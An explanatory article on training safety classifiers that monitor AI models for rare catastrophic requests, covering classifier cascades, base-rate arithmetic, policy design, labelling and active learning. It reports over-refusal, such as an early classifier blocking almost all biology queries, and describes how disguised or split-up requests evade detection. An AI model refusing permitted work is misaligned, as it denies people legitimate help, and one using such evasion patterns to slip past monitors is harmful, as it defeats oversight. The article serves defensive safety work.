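# Training safety classifiers when the most dangerous requests are the rarest

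## What these classifiers do and why rare requests are hard to catch

A safety classifier is a program that reads the traffic between people and an AI model and estimates how likely each request or answer is to belong to a prohibited category. AI companies use these classifiers for many purposes, including detecting harassment and identifying users at risk of suicide. Some classifiers detect requests in catastrophic categories, where a successful request could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage. Examples include requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Very few people ever send such requests, so engineers have few examples for training and testing a classifier, and most of what it flags will be harmless.

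### Where a classifier sits and what follows a flag

A safety classifier can monitor a language model at several points. An input classifier reads only the request, an output classifier reads only the answer, and an exchange classifier reads both. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. All of these are separate from the model's own training to refuse harmful requests.

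According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's help page for a model released in June 2026, safety checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory and content from connected services. An uploaded document can therefore trigger a flag when the user's own message would not.

Judging every request carefully takes a lot of compute, so companies often build a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every request and a more compute-intensive one judges only those the first flags. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a cascade on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, where a probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which judges the input and the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (July 2026), the safety document for that family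 of models, describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same request.

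The simplest response to a flag is to block the request, but developers also use others. On two of the GPT-5.6 models, when activations point to harmful content, the system pauses the answer while it runs a second check, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. Anthropic more often sends the request to another model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers in place of Fable 5. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Flags can also count against an account. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a set level of risk may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, after which the company may tighten the account's limits, suspend it or ban it.

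What a company can reasonably do with a flag depends on how often flags are wrong, because a mistake does much more harm under some of these responses than under others. A student whose question about toxins goes to a weaker model gets a somewhat worse answer, while a researcher who loses an account can no longer use the tool. Anthropic's billing rules follow the same logic on a small scale. The company charges for requests it blocks before any output only in the categories where it reports its lowest false-alarm rates, including biology.

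### The arithmetic of a rare event

A classifier usually produces a score, and the system flags requests that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. For example, a classifier with a given threshold might produce the following results on a billion requests, one in a million of which is harmful.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | All requests |
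|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 950 | 500,000 | 500,950 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 999,499,000 | 999,499,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all requests that are harmful: 1,000 in a billion, or 0.0001%.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
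- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags: about 500,000 of 999,999,000, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 950 of 500,950, or about 0.2%.

If one request in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests while flagging one in 2,000 harmless ones, a flagged request has about a one in 527 chance of being harmful. That makes it roughly 1,900 times more likely to be harmful than a random request, but it is still almost certainly harmless.

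The general relation follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is tiny, the false positives in the denominator far outnumber the true positives. With perfect recall, the classifier would catch 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 950, but precision would stay at about 0.2%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall about five-hundredfold, to just under one in a million.

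Accuracy, the share of all requests that a classifier sorts correctly, hides all of this. The classifier in the table is 99.95% accurate, but a program that never flags anything is 99.9999% accurate, because it errs only on the 1,000 harmful requests. OpenAI researchers had the same problem when they audited the people who labelled their training data. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that "accuracy can be arbitrarily high due to the abundance of true negatives", meaning harmless examples correctly left alone. They stopped choosing audit samples at random and instead checked, in each category, ten examples that the labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%.

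*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, August 2000) applied this argument to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The paper begins with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

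Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. If it caught every intrusion but had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. He also doubted that operators would tolerate many false alarms, because studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

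Axelsson's alarms all went to one security officer, whereas an AI classifier can respond to an alarm automatically, so the two should be compared with some care. Reviewing the 500,000 false alarms in the table at five minutes each would take one person about twenty years. If the classifier only switches flagged requests to a weaker model, the false alarms would irritate users on one request in 2,000, and a company may well accept that. A precision of 0.2% can be tolerable for switching models automatically, but it would be indefensible as grounds for a ban.

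A cascade also changes the calculation, because harmful requests make up a larger share of what reaches its second stage. Suppose a second classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would keep about 900 of the 950 catches and cut the false alarms from 500,000 to 5,000, which raises precision to about 15%. This estimate is probably too optimistic. The first stage flagged those harmless requests because they look harmful, and the second classifier may well make the same mistake.

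### How rare the requests are

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but researchers have measured base rates for less extreme categories. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives newer figures for signs of suicidal thinking, of psychosis or mania, and of unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot.

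| Category | Share of prompts or messages | Share of weekly users | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | not given | Markov and colleagues |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Hateful threats | 0.017% | not given | Markov and colleagues |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | OpenAI |

The rows are only loosely comparable. The 2022 self-harm category covers graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it, while the 2025 message figure for suicide includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The figures also depend on whether they count users or messages, since the share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. OpenAI calls its numbers initial estimates and warns that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

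Even so, these categories are common compared with the worked example. At 0.05% of messages, signs of suicidal thinking would be 500 times as frequent as a one-in-a-million weapons request. With the same 95% recall and 0.05% false positive rate, about 49% of a classifier's suicide flags would be correct, against 0.2% of its weapons flags. Methods that work for ordinary content moderation can therefore produce mostly false alarms on catastrophic categories, even when the classifier's recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

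No AI company appears to have published a comparable rate for weapons requests. The nearest public figure is a count from a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, July 2026). In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had detected or otherwise knew of "hundreds" of such users worldwide, and most of their questions were about poisons. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real.

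ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that October, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). Hundreds of people would be between one in a million and one in eight million of those users. This estimate is very rough and could be too high or too low. It leaves out people OpenAI failed to notice, which makes it too low. It also counts people over a whole summer, not requests, and if weapons questions follow the pattern of the mental health figures, the share of messages would be several times smaller than the share of users. Finally, it mixes poisons, which can kill one person, with weapons that could kill thousands. One in a million is a reasonable order of magnitude, but only for illustration.

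### Four separate problems

Rarity causes three difficulties, which call for different remedies. The most obvious is a shortage of examples to learn from. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts, Markov and colleagues could have expected fewer than two hateful threats. If only one request in a million were harmful, people would have to read a million requests, on average, to find one. Random sampling is impractical at such low rates, so Markov and colleagues used text written by a language model and active learning, in which people use the current classifier to help choose what to label next. They also tried public collections of labelled text, but models trained on them performed poorly on OpenAI's real traffic, where prompts were usually much longer. This difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

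An unbalanced set of training examples can also teach a classifier to treat harmless words as signs of harm. An early version of the OpenAI classifier labelled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such words had appeared so often in hateful training examples. A weapons classifier could make the same error with the name of a pathogen and flag medical students who type it. Companies also cannot easily pool their examples. OpenAI shares its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected outsiders because the scenarios might themselves be hazardous.

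Because harmful requests are rare, there are few examples to test a classifier on, however well it has learned its task. People can estimate precision fairly easily by checking a sample of the flagged requests. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the harmful requests that the classifier missed. In the worked example, those are 50 among 999.5 million unflagged requests, or about one in 20 million. Spot checks are very unlikely to find them, and an estimate based on the few that do turn up has a wide margin of error.

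Developers therefore assemble test sets by hand. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and, for behaviours it had not observed in use, synthetic examples written by a language model. How well recall measured on such a mixture carries over to real attacks depends on how closely the mixture resembles them, and developers lack the natural examples they would need to check.

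More data would ease both of those shortages, but it would not by itself stop false alarms from outnumbering correct detections, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Dealing with false alarms requires a far lower false positive rate, more stages of checking, or a response mild enough that errors do little damage.

The fourth problem is that someone with a serious plan to cause mass harm has every reason not to ask for help plainly. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI says it expects people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons to do so mainly by persistently probing for dual-use material, meaning information with both legitimate and harmful uses. In cybersecurity, it also expects users to combine individually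 permissible steps into a harmful whole, across sessions and accounts. Each request may then show no sign of danger on its own. OpenAI says the same of conversations about self-harm and harm to others, where signals can be subtle or "spread across messages".

Disguise makes the other problems worse, because the harmful requests that a company finds in its traffic are disproportionately the careless ones. Suppose that of the 1,000 harmful requests in the worked example, 990 come from curious or clumsy people and ten come from capable people who hide their purpose. A classifier that caught 948 of the 990 and two of the ten would still have 95% recall overall, but its recall would be only 20% on the ten requests most likely to end in a catastrophe. If the test set contained none of those ten, the classifier's developers would have no way to know about the lower figure.

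OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that someone making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If each attempt were independent, a classifier that caught only half of such requests would let ten in a row through about once in a thousand tries. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works on one request will often work on the next. Repetition is also an imperfect sign of bad intent, since a virologist with a legitimate project will ask about viruses day after day.

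Some ambiguity would remain even if a classifier saw the whole conversation. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Two people can send the same question for opposite reasons, and a classifier that sees only the question has to treat them alike. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that most were legitimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that the classifiers for all topics together left over 95% of sessions unaffected. They could still have affected tens of thousands of sessions in every million, far more than any plausible number of people planning mass murder. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August 2026, but still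 advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development on its help page.

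## Writing the rules for what must be caught

Before engineers can collect examples, someone has to decide which requests count as harmful. The rule can cover a whole topic, such as dangerous viruses, only requests for a certain level of practical detail, or only requests from people who appear to mean harm. Most written policies combine these approaches, each of which has different flaws.

### Topic, detail or intent

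A topic rule is the simplest to apply because the classifier only has to recognise what a message is about. Users gain nothing by inventing a respectable reason for asking. But almost everyone who raises a dangerous topic is harmless, so the rule produces many false alarms, as Anthropic's early block on nearly all biology did. A topic rule can also miss a request that never names the topic.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of topic with 47 sets of three prompts. Each set keeps the same kind of protein-design task but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The team subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. This gap was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, with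 no improvement on the dangerous targets. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap, about 79 percentage points, although six other models refused more often overall.

However, like any topic rule, the answer key can flag requests that a model may be right to help with. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, may be the start of an antidote. For a separate set of 15 prompts that every model ought to refuse, the team required more than a listed organism. Each request had to aim explicitly at increasing harm, ask for a procedure, mention no defensive purpose and be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree on it.

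A rule about detail leaves the topic open and restricts only the knowledge that would help someone carry out an attack. This avoids blocking most students and many researchers, but the line is hard to draw and apply. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 biology prompts into three tiers. They would have models refuse the 249 most dangerous for all general users, answer 149 on dual-use research for verified scientists, and answer the other 144 for anyone. Some of those 144 are close to the boundary by design.

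Of the 52 models the team tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the restricted prompts, 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary, so they probably overstate how often it would refuse an ordinary biology question. One theme, which the team left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four best models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

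These scores are for whole systems, where a refusal may come from the model or from a classifier, and the prompts contain no jailbreaks. Still, they suggest that a developer can catch more restricted requests without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on permitted prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. By July, nearly all of its refusals came from a filter outside the model.

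An intent rule catches people with a bad purpose only if they state it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models received two requests for identical actions on cloud storage. The models refused one and complied with the other purely because the opening words differed. An intent rule can also raise false alarms on novelists, historians and security analysts, who write about attacks without planning any.

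Linder and colleagues would judge the technical content instead. They rate a request on how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise the answer shows, how far it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. For example, checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit the flaws contributes a lot, and doing that as well as finding targets and running the code against them nearly completes the attack. They acknowledge that someone could split an attack into small requests that each score low, so they also want controls that check for patterns across requests.

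A short policy in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) combines these approaches. It tells a language model to answer yes if a conversation links biological agents to deliberate harm, or if it gives actionable guidance for a weapon, even in a hypothetical or academic setting. The model should answer no if the purpose is clearly medical, educational, historical or defensive and the conversation contains no guidance for an attack.

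### A constitution with two lists

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones cause problems under all of these rules. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 from OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of such requests, and that the model itself refused a further 6.2%. OR-Bench covers many kinds of apparent harm, so these figures are not specific to weapons. One remedy is to write down what a classifier must let through as well as what it must catch.

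Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote their rules as a constitution, a plain-language document that lists restricted and permitted content. A language model writes training examples from both lists, and the classifier learns from them. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

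The restricted list in the team's published constitution for chemical weapons covers chemicals on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It includes stages of work such as acquisition, production and delivery, as well as attempts to get around export controls and suppliers' checks.

The permitted list is much longer than the restricted one. Much of it is ordinary chemistry, including household cleaners, school laboratory work and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". It also includes harmless requests from outside chemistry, several of which use the vocabulary of the restricted list, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier that had only learned to react to "purification" or "release system" would wrongly flag these. Finally, the list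 includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as forging an identity card, because they are outside this classifier's scope.

Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. They tested this indirectly by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from the list, keeping the same pool of other harmless text in both cases, and comparing how many attacks each version caught at the same false positive rate. Including the list improved detection by over 40%. A classifier trained without it presumably gives high scores to more harmless text, so engineers have to raise the threshold to stay within their limit on false alarms, which lets more attacks through. To catch as many attacks without the list, they would have to accept more false alarms, but the experiment does not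 show how many more.

Leaving out any one of the three kinds of permitted content also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary work, the team reduced false alarms by adding categories that an earlier version had wrongly flagged and retraining. Companies can use the same process when a rule turns out to be too broad, as Anthropic's biology rule for Fable 5 did.

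The false positive rate fell during the project. An early prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, while an improved system refused about 1.74%. The drop can't be attributed to the permitted list alone, because the team also changed the thresholds and the training data.

Even with a careful constitution, a classifier may misjudge technical material that is too difficult for it. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that much of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, not the wording of the rules.

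### Who can label

People still have to label natural examples and check synthetic ones, and they need rules at least as clear as those the classifier needs. Markov and colleagues found that labellers with imprecise instructions relied on their own judgement, and that the model learned poorly from the inconsistent labels. The team therefore wrote narrower subcategories with as little overlap as possible. Some describe permitted content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it.

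They also held regular calibration sessions to discuss borderline cases and items on which outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed. After each round they added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

When positives are rare, accuracy is as misleading a measure of labellers as it is of classifiers. At the rate OpenAI measured for hateful threats, 1,000 random prompts have an 84% chance of containing none, in which case a labeller who marks everything harmless gets a perfect score. For a category as rare as one in a million, that chance is 99.9%. Companies usually send labellers a higher share of harmful prompts than raw traffic contains, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

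OpenAI's method of auditing 20 items per category avoids most of this waste. Ten are items that labellers marked as undesired, which show whether labellers apply the label too freely. The other ten are items that the model scored above 50%. These are likely to include undesired content that labellers passed as harmless, so they give a rough estimate of the labellers' recall. The team treated the auditors' labels as correct and calculated each category's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A low score meant that the category's labellers needed retraining.

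Twenty items is a small sample, though. A labeller who gets ten out of ten right could still have an error rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence), so the method depends on repeated audits. It also cannot find harmful content that both the labeller and the model overlook, which is the most worrying kind in a catastrophic category.

Markov and colleagues also looked for labelling mistakes by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the existing label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited items had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged items. This would probably work much less well with only a few dozen positives to divide between the halves.

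For weapons, clear instructions cannot fully replace expertise, because a layperson cannot reliably tell a dangerous protocol from a textbook one. Marshall and colleagues recruited 15 specialists with doctorates to write their prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval, and the specialists then wrote more prompts to fill gaps in coverage. Marshall and colleagues still concede that judgements about where risk begins are subjective. Linder and colleagues told their cybersecurity experts to ignore stated intent when labelling, and used cases where the experts disagreed to refine the categories.

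This process yielded 542 biology prompts, a reasonable number for a test set but small for training. Experts are too scarce to label in bulk, so companies probably get more from them by having them write rules, settle borderline cases and audit other people's labels.

### Examples that labellers may not see or hold

For some categories, secrecy or the law prevents labellers from seeing the examples. US law restricts nuclear weapon design information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. A company without cleared staff cannot collect examples of the most dangerous answers, and its labellers cannot confirm whether a suspicious answer is correct. The company has to rely on signs of danger that are not secret, such as the list of nuclear risk indicators that US officials prepared for Anthropic.

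Sexual images of children pose the same difficulty in its strictest form, although they are not a catastrophic category in the sense used here. Possessing them is a crime in the United States and many other countries, with narrow exceptions, so a company cannot assemble a labelled collection as it would for hate speech. Specialist organisations distribute digital fingerprints of known images, and a company can compare uploads with these without keeping the images. But fingerprints only identify copies of images someone has already found, and a classifier for new ones needs some other source of training data.

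Biology examples are usually legal to hold but risky to publish. Marshall and colleagues share their prompts only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their 15 most dangerous prompts but publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the text. A researcher who later obtains a prompt through approved channels can use the code to check that nobody has altered it. Outsiders cannot use the code to judge whether a prompt was labelled correctly, so they have to take the label on trust.

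### Classifiers that read the policy

A company with a clear policy but few examples can give the policy directly to a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made for this purpose. Each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, and returns a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier learns them from labelled examples and has to be retrained when the rules change.

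OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and categories with too few examples to train on. Catastrophic categories often fit all three descriptions. The method still requires some labelled data. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal version, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy questions. A new category then needs no training examples of its own, but developers still need some examples to test it.

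OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with general-purpose ones. In the hardest test, each model had to judge a text against several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. One of the other two tests used the public data that Markov and colleagues released, and the other used ToxicChat, a collection of user requests to a chatbot.

| Model | All verdicts right | 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
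|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Training a model to apply policies clearly helped on the hardest test, where gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beat the model it was built from by about 14 percentage points. Neither public test focuses on weapons, so these scores are weak evidence about performance on catastrophic categories.

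Sharma and colleagues compared prompted and trained classifiers on chemical weapons. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier in three ways: with instructions alone (zero-shot), with instructions to reason before answering (chain-of-thought), and with 32 worked examples from the training data (32-shot). The trained classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they blocked more jailbreaks, caused a smaller increase in refusals on real traffic and cost less to run than any of the prompted ones. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped but made the prompt longer.

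The zero-shot prompt asked about information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons but did not include the constitution's long lists, so this was not a full test of training against reading the policy. The prompted model was also older than the reasoning models that OpenAI later trained for the task, so the gap may have narrowed since. It has probably not closed, because OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

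Compute also limits how widely a company can use a policy-reading model. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. A cascade like the one it uses in biology needs less compute, but requests that the first classifier misses never reach the reasoning model.

It is also uncertain how closely such models follow the text. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a policy, deleted only the rules it broke, and had three small models judge it again. The right verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety model, switched in only 36%. With the whole policy deleted, the models called almost everything safe, so they were using the policy but not reliably applying its individual rules. Larger models may do better, but a company that relaxes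 a rule cannot assume that its classifier will follow the change. To check, it needs examples from both sides of the new line.

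## Finding real examples in traffic

The best examples are in a company's own traffic, because they show how real users phrase requests to its models. For most categories in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, adding labelled traffic improved the classifier more than adding synthetic text did. But labellers can read only a tiny share of the traffic, so the company has to choose carefully what they see.

### Letting the classifier choose

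Markov and colleagues made this choice with active learning, repeating four steps:

1. They drew a large random pool of traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier.
2. They selected items in three ways. Some were random, which kept part of the training data representative of real traffic. Some had high scores in a category and so were likely to be harmful. Others had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, a method known as uncertainty sampling.
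3. They merged the selections and reweighted them to make the mix more varied. The weights followed the square root of the counts, so a type of traffic 100 times as common as another got only ten times the weight.
4. People labelled the result, and the team retrained the classifier and started again.

To test the procedure, the team began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples and chose about 2,000 to label. They then ran the same experiment with random selection.

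| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active selection | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1× |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1× |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6× |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3× |

About 40% of the actively selected items broke at least one rule, against 3.4% of the random ones. Over three rounds, active selection found roughly 40 hateful threats and random selection found about two. The 22-fold increase is imprecise because it depends on so few random finds, but the increases were large in every category. The classifier trained on the actively selected items also improved more in each category than the one trained on random items.

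OpenAI still works in much the same way. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which documents its free moderation classifier, describes a continuous loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and targeted synthetic examples. None of the classifier's 13 categories is specific to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The nearest covers advice on illegal acts that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. The documentation also gives no yields, so it is little help in judging how well the loop works for catastrophic categories.

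### When the pool contains almost nothing

Active learning can only select examples that are already in the pool. At the rate OpenAI measured in user prompts, a pool of 500,000 samples would contain about 85 hateful threats, and OpenAI's procedure found about 13 per round. If one request in a million were harmful, a pool of the same size would contain an average of 0.5 harmful requests. It would have a 61% chance of containing none, and the chance that all three rounds' pools contained none would be 22%.

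If one request in a million is positive, a pool of 500,000 requests contains half a positive on average. Labeling 2,000 requests from that pool therefore can't yield more than half a positive on average, even if the selection rule picks every positive in the pool. A rule that good would raise the share of positives 250-fold over random selection, which is the most any rule can achieve when choosing 2,000 requests from 500,000.

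The pool a company needs is:

pool size = positives wanted / (base rate × share of the pool's positives that the rule selects)

If one request in a million is a positive, finding 100 positives with a perfect selection rule would take a pool of 100 million requests on average. A 95% chance of finding at least 100 would require about 117 million. If the rule selected only half of the positives, finding 100 would take an average of 200 million requests.

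Scoring that many requests is feasible for a large company, which may already run a classifier on all its traffic, but labelling is harder. With 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, a classifier would flag 95 of the 100 positives in a pool of 100 million, along with about 50,000 harmless requests. An expert who spent a minute reading each one would need about five months of full-time work. That might be affordable, but a new category doesn't have a classifier this accurate yet, and an early version with a 1% false positive rate would flag a million harmless requests.

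Active learning can still work at very low base rates if the pool is large and the first classifier is good. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, looked for pairs of duplicate questions on Quora. About one pair in 300,000 was a duplicate, so the pool of 38 billion pairs held more than 120,000 duplicates. In a simulation with 232,100 labels, random sampling found one duplicate pair, while uncertainty sampling found 87,594.

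A pretrained language model can represent each question as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and questions with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Before anyone had labelled anything, the team could therefore start with the most similar pairs, many of which were likely to match. Similarity is a much poorer guide to danger when training a weapons classifier, because a request from a vaccine researcher can look almost the same as one from an attacker.

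Their other finding is more encouraging for catastrophic categories. A classifier trained on every positive in the pool plus randomly chosen negatives reached an average precision (precision combined across all levels of recall) of 22.2%. Uncertainty sampling reached 32.5% with fewer positives, so it must have found more useful negatives. An AI company has plenty of useful negatives in its traffic even when it has almost no positives. Each false alarm that an expert corrects is a hard negative, meaning a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one.

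A prompted language model can also do the first round of labelling. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a Google method that works this way. The model labels a large pool of examples, clustering finds where the positive and negative labels overlap, and experts review only the examples in those overlaps. Google reportedly cut its training data by a factor of up to 10,000 with no loss of performance. This would save a lot of expert time, but the experts would still see only the cases that the model found confusing.

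### The blind spot

Apart from a random share, OpenAI's procedure selects requests for labeling when the classifier's score is high or uncertain. An unfamiliar kind of harmful request may score near zero. If the random share also misses it, nobody labels it, and the next classifier makes the same mistake. A company could find many harmful requests in every round without ever finding that kind.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against religious groups. They started each classifier with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. The final classifiers' recall, averaged over 25 runs, was:

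| Selection method | Hate speech against Muslims | Hate speech against other religious groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Random sampling | 49% | 17% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. It found 101 hateful comments, 93% of them about the omitted groups, while uncertainty sampling found 69, with 39% about those groups.

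The biased start explains only part of uncertainty sampling's failure, since it also did badly on the group it had seen. Even when the first examples covered all the religious groups, its classifier caught only 5% of the hate speech. In a second test, on news articles, almost every method easily recovered a topic missing from the first examples, so the blind spot depends on the task. Disguised weapons requests are probably closer to the hate speech case, because they would be hard for the classifier to recognise even after it had seen a few.

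Standard scores were little help in detecting the problem. One method had an F1 score of 0.12, not significantly worse than the best, but its classifier caught only 10% of hate speech against the omitted groups. A company would not know which groups to check. If it knew which ones its examples omitted, it could search for the missing examples.

Looking for unfamiliar items is also much less efficient when harm is rarer. If one request in a million were harmful, harmful requests would be more than 10,000 times rarer than hateful comments were in this experiment. Almost everything that looked new would then be harmless, and even discriminative active learning might use up its labels without finding a positive.

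### Searching on purpose

People can also search for examples instead of waiting for a classifier to suggest them. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), Attenberg and Provost studied this approach for advertisers who wanted to keep their adverts off web pages with hate speech, pornography and similar content. Such pages could be as rare as one in ten million. The working paper covers the same research as *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

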